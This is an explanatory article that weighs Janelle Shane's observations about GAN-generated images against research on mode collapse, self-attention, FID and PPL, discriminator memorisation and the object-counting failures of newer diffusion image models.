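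The uniform types at step 690 could count as partial mode collapse. A sudden dissolve into chaos is closer to what Brock and colleagues call training collapse. In BigGAN, some of the generator's layers amplified certain patterns more and more during training, and this amplification exploded at collapse. Neither problem lasted in Shane's run, since its pictures were more varied and more recognisable by the end. Her cat model's pictures all looked alike because its training frames did, so they are not an example of mode collapse.

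She also warned in March that training on larger collections could become unstable. But BigGAN, which tended to collapse on ImageNet, stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps on the larger collection of 292 million photographs.

Shane concluded from the stalled baking run that long training usually leads to "a gradual stagnation" rather than accelerating progress. This is a reasonable description of one network learning from one fixed set of pictures, although progress can continue slowly for a long time. NVIDIA, for example, extended the training of StyleGAN's face version from 12 million images to 25 million because its FID was still falling slowly.

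In 2021, Shane tried to get pictures out of BigGAN with Big Sleep, a program by Ryan Murdock, and described the results in *Searching for Bernie* on AI Weirdness. Big Sleep uses another network, CLIP, to score how well a picture matches a phrase, then adjusts BigGAN's input to raise the score. Many of her searches ended in neon blobs or blank white. "Tyrannosaurus Rex with lasers" grew more finely textured but still looked like a dog. For Shane, results like these explain why people who program AI are amused by the suggestion that a system could reach superintelligence simply by running for a very long time.

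She is right that leaving a program running is not enough. But Big Sleep was searching for the best picture that BigGAN, a finished network, could make. It wasn't training the network, so a year of searching would not have made BigGAN any better at dinosaurs. Even a stalled training run is little evidence of how good the next model will be, because researchers can change the design, the data and the training method. In June 2020, Karras and colleagues cut the best published FID on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny pictures, from 5.59 to 2.42. They used their new training method and some tuning of the network, but no new training pictures.

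## Why did the networks get textures right and objects wrong?

Varied training pictures can make a subject harder to learn, but they don't explain why the networks got textures right and objects wrong. StyleGAN2's versions of the baking show had neat bunting and bakers with too many arms, rather than being blurry throughout. Shane proposed a mechanism in spring 2020. Researchers had already been working on the problem for several years, and they mainly suspected a different part of the network.

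### Stacked patterns

In March 2020, Shane wrote on AI Weirdness that a neural network usually builds an image by stacking many repeating features and adjusting the balance between them. That would make it good at anything that repeats. In her baking-show pictures, distant trees and tent columns came out much better than people, one of whom had wrinkles like the segments of a grub. In a May post on the same site, she added that to draw an eye, the network must balance its patterns to build an eye in one spot and suppress eyes everywhere else. Poor balance produces stripes or "rows of extra mouths".

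Four cosine waves show how this could happen:

cos x + cos 2x + cos 3x + cos 4x

At x = 0, every wave equals 1 and the total is 4. At x = π, the waves equal −1, 1, −1 and 1, so the total is 0. The peak at x = 0 can stand for a mouth. If cos x and cos 3x are missing, the total is 2 at both points, which makes two equal mouths. If those two waves are present at half strength, the totals are 3 and 1, which makes a mouth and a fainter copy. The copy appears because the other two waves also peak at π, and cos x and cos 3x cancel that peak only at full strength.

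This is only an analogy, because a generator doesn't keep a list of waves. Most of its layers are convolutions, which apply the same small learned filters at every position in a feature map. That does favour repetition, since similar inputs in two places give similar outputs. StyleGAN2 also literally adds images together. As Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) explain in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, its generator makes a version of the picture at each of several resolutions, enlarges the smaller ones and sums them, but these versions differ in their level of detail and are not sets of stripes.

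Shane also thought that excessive repetition could help people spot generated images. Researchers had found a related clue, usually too fine for the eye to see, that comes from the way a generator enlarges its starting grid. One way to double a row of pixels is to put a zero after each value, so that 5, 5, 5 becomes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0. This creates a pattern that repeats every two pixels, which later filters have to smooth away. An image's frequency spectrum shows how strong the patterns of each size are. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) traces regular bright spots in the spectrum of generated faces to this kind of enlargement. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020), researchers trained StyleGAN on bedrooms with three methods of enlargement, and the more elaborate methods left weaker traces.

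Generated images can still be detected, even with better enlargement methods. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes another trace, at the finest scales, in images from a variety of generators.

Shane was therefore right that repetition can reveal that an image was generated. But this doesn't confirm her explanation of the extra mouths, because a face with one perfect mouth goes through the same enlargement steps and can have the same pixel-scale pattern.

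### Parts that are far apart

In his 2016 tutorial, Goodfellow showed GAN-generated animals with the wrong number of body parts, including "Fallout Cow", which seemed to be both two-legged and four-legged. He wrote that once a newer method had reduced mode collapse, the most obvious remaining defects were in counting, perspective and global structure. He expected better network designs to fix many of them.

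In *Self-Attention Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), Zhang, Goodfellow and colleagues noted that GANs often drew dogs with realistic fur but no clearly separate feet. They suggested that this was because a convolution filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so information about one end of a dog has to pass through several layers before it can affect the other end. Fur can look right patch by patch, but giving a dog four legs requires coordinating patches that may be far apart.

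Their remedy, self-attention, lets every location in a feature map draw on every other location directly. For each location, the network does the following:

1. It gives every location a score for how relevant its features are.
2. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
3. It uses those weights to average the features from all the locations.
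4. It multiplies the average by a learned number, γ, and adds the result to the original features.

Both the generator and the discriminator use self-attention. Training starts with γ at 0, so the networks rely on nearby information at first and gradually bring in distant information.

On ImageNet, adding attention on 64×64 feature maps improved the FID from 22.96 to 18.65. Attention on 32×32 maps did slightly better, at 18.28, but attention on 8×8 maps made no difference. The paper's headline improvement, from 27.62 to 18.65, is larger because it compares the finished system with an earlier team's model. Extra weights alone don't explain the gain, since the FID was 27.33 when the team replaced the attention layer on the 32×32 maps with ordinary layers that had the same number of weights.

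The results for individual categories are better evidence for the explanation. The new model improved on the earlier one most for subjects with a complicated structure, such as goldfish and Saint Bernards, and less for valleys and stone walls, which are mostly texture.

Attention did not solve the problem. BigGAN built on this design and kept the attention layer, but it still drew spiders with far too many legs. Brock and colleagues found that BigGAN generated dogs much more easily than crowds or unaligned faces. They explained that dogs make up a large part of ImageNet and are mostly distinguished by their texture, while crowds are rarer and have more large-scale structure. Like Shane, they also pointed out that people are more sensitive to the details in some of the difficult categories.

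Shane's explanation, that consistent training pictures make a subject easier, doesn't fit BigGAN's dogs so well. Nobody had aligned the dog photographs, and the dogs' texture and the large number of photographs are a better explanation. Brock and colleagues did not test these two factors separately, so it is hard to know how well BigGAN would have drawn dogs if they had been as rare in the training data as crowds.

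### A score that can miss a broken cat

FID, the usual score for GANs, made this weakness harder to see because it relies on the internal measurements of an image classifier. Karras and colleagues point to research showing that classifiers trained on ImageNet depend much more on texture than on shape, while people do the opposite. The classifier might therefore classify a lump of realistic fur as a cat.

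Karras and colleagues found a striking example in two networks trained on LSUN Cat. One was the original StyleGAN, and the other was a copy of StyleGAN2 saved early in its training. Their FIDs were identical, but StyleGAN2 produced "cat-shaped objects more often". Another measure, perceptual path length (PPL), did separate them:

| Network | FID | PPL |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 8.53 | 924 |
| StyleGAN2, early copy | 8.53 | 387 |
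| StyleGAN2, finished | 6.93 | 439 |

PPL measures how abruptly the picture changes as the input changes. Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, gives the formula, which in simplified form is:

PPL = E[d(G(t), G(t + ε)) / ε²]

Here G(t) is the picture at a point on a path through latent space, and G(t + ε) is the picture a tiny step further. The function d estimates how different the two would look to a person, and E is an average over many such steps. Borji gives a step size, ε, of 0.0001.

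It isn't obvious why a smoother generator should draw better cats. Karras and colleagues suspect that, because the discriminator penalises broken pictures, the generator can improve fastest by stretching the parts of latent space that produce good ones. This would squeeze the broken pictures into small regions where the image changes quickly. Consistent with this, the StyleGAN cats with the lowest individual PPL scores were clearly more coherent than those with the highest. A low PPL is not enough, because a generator that drew the same cat every time would score 0. StyleGAN2's training therefore encourages steps of a given size in latent space to change the picture by a constant, nonzero amount.

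StyleGAN2 was trained on the same cat photographs as StyleGAN but drew more of its cats in the shape of a cat. This qualifies Shane's claim that the difference between StyleGAN's faces and its cats was all in the training data. The photographs made the task difficult, but the design of the network also affected the results.

The network's design also affected how it drew faces. The original StyleGAN learned to make small images first and then larger ones, which made some details tend to appear in particular positions in the frame. When a generated face turned, its teeth could stay lined up with the camera. StyleGAN2 dropped this training method.

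NVIDIA's researchers knew about FID's weakness but still used the lowest FID to choose which saved copy of each network to report. Borji describes another test that shows the same kind of gap, in which Ravuri and Vinyals trained a classifier only on pictures from BigGAN-deep and then tried it on real photographs. It did much worse than one trained on real photographs, and neither FID nor the Inception Score predicted such results.

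### Did the GAN think its pictures looked real?

Shane's Halloween remark that the GAN "thought" its pictures looked real doesn't fit BigGAN's discriminator either. The discriminator seems to have had little trouble telling generated pictures from photographs during training. Brock and colleagues report that its loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, approached zero.

With BigGAN's hinge loss, a real photograph adds max(0, 1 − D) to the discriminator's loss, and a generated picture adds max(0, 1 + D), where D is the score the discriminator gives the image. A real photograph that scores 1.3 adds nothing, and neither does a generated picture that scores −1.2. A generated picture that scores 0.5 adds 1.5. An average loss near zero therefore means the discriminator was confidently rejecting nearly all the generated pictures.

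The discriminator may not have detected the extra legs. Brock and colleagues also tested discriminators on real photographs. They were right more than 98 percent of the time on photographs from the training set, but only 50 to 55 percent of the time on photographs they had never processed, which is no better than guessing. The discriminators had memorised their training pictures, so they might reject a spider with 17 legs simply because the picture was new to them.

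A discriminator can still be useful when it wins this easily. The generator's hinge loss is −D, so a small improvement in the score lowers the loss by the same amount whether the picture is terrible or good. Goodfellow had argued in 2016 that it was fine for the discriminator to overpower the generator, provided the generator still received usable corrections. Brock and colleagues likewise thought the discriminator's memorising was consistent with its role, which is to give the generator a useful learning signal, not to judge new photographs.

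The original StyleGAN shows how a flaw can survive this process. Most of its pictures contained a blob like a water droplet, and Karras and colleagues were puzzled that the discriminator hadn't eliminated it. They traced the blob to a step that rescaled each feature map separately and could erase information about the maps' relative strengths. The generator had apparently learned to preserve this information by creating one very strong spot. The droplet was missing from perhaps one picture in a thousand, and those pictures were badly corrupted. Once the team redesigned the rescaling step, the droplets disappeared.

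GANs can also leave other consistent flaws. *Sequential Training of GANs Against GAN Classifiers Reveals Correlated Knowledge Gaps* (Pathak and Dufour, 2023) discusses new classifiers, separate from the original discriminator, that can recognise a finished GAN's pictures. They could not do this if the generator had matched real photographs perfectly.

### Ten kittens

In mid-2022, Shane tried DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that uses diffusion. In *The Kitten Effect* on AI Weirdness, she reported that it drew one kitten in a basket well but ten kittens badly, with extra earholes in the middle of a face. One kitten in a herd on a plain had eyes in its stomach. She had first noticed the effect in StyleGAN's cats, and DALL-E 2's results showed that it wasn't limited to GANs.

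She suspected that the problem was the size of each kitten rather than the number. To check, she asked for a single kitten at the far end of a large room, and it came out much worse than the close-up. The wood grain in the room was sharp, so the picture had enough pixels for fine detail. A few images can't settle the question, but the test was sensible because it changed only the kitten's size and kept the number at one. It covers how well DALL-E 2 draws each kitten, but not whether it draws the right number.

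Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, tested the number separately. They asked five openly available models for between 2 and 30 objects and had people count the objects in 3,088 pictures. The models generally followed small numbers. When two requests between 2 and 8 led to different counts, the larger request produced more objects at least 80 percent of the time. For requests from 12 to 30, FLUX.1-dev never drew exactly the right number, and Qwen-Image, the most accurate, did so in 21 percent of its pictures. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium typically drew between four and nine objects for any request from 12 to 30.

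Yue and Vance then started Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from a noisy grid that already contained the right number of objects. The model drew the right number 59 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent when it had only the text prompt. It could often draw a large group once it had a layout, so much of the difficulty lay in turning a number into a layout. GANs had a similar problem with legs, drawing convincing pieces in the wrong arrangement.

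Larger numbers are harder still. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on requests for up to 100 objects. The score is roughly 1 minus the relative error, so drawing 15 objects instead of 20 would score 0.75. For a single kind of object, FLUX.2 dev scored 0.56 on requests for 1 to 25 and 0.08 on requests for 76 to 100. All five commercial systems scored below 0.75 in the lower range and no more than 0.16 in the upper one. People had trouble agreeing on the counts in the most crowded pictures, so the scores in the upper range are less reliable.

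Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that crowding is part of the cause. Suppose a picture has room for 100 separate objects, the generator places each one at random, and any two that land in the same place merge. A picture with 10 objects would lose about 0.4 of them to merging on average, and one with 20 would lose about 1.8, so doubling the number of objects roughly quadruples the loss. Asking for a grid should reduce merging, and grids did score highest of the three layouts the researchers requested. A generator could also make more room by drawing everything smaller, but if Shane was right about size, each object would look worse.

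These tests count whole objects, while Shane's strangest pictures had the wrong number of legs or eyes. Fewer tests cover body parts, but the improvement is clear. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) gave ChatGPT three attempts at each of a set of awkward descriptions. In November 2024, it failed on 11 of them. By July 2025, it was much better, though not perfect.

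Hands still go wrong in some newer pictures. In *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test built from images with obvious faults, the faults in Midjourney pictures were most often in hands and limbs. A checklist in *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) covers extra fingers, fused fingers and fingers that merge into objects, much like the fingers of BigGAN's fishermen. Neither the test nor the checklist can show how common such mistakes are.

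The newest commercial models are probably better than these results suggest. The OpenAI pictures in NumBench came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* now recommends two much later models, Flare and Sunburst. In April 2026, Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* described a version that was billed as better at lettering and had a "thinking" mode. In early testing reported in Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026), the September version was much better at keeping people and pets looking like themselves.
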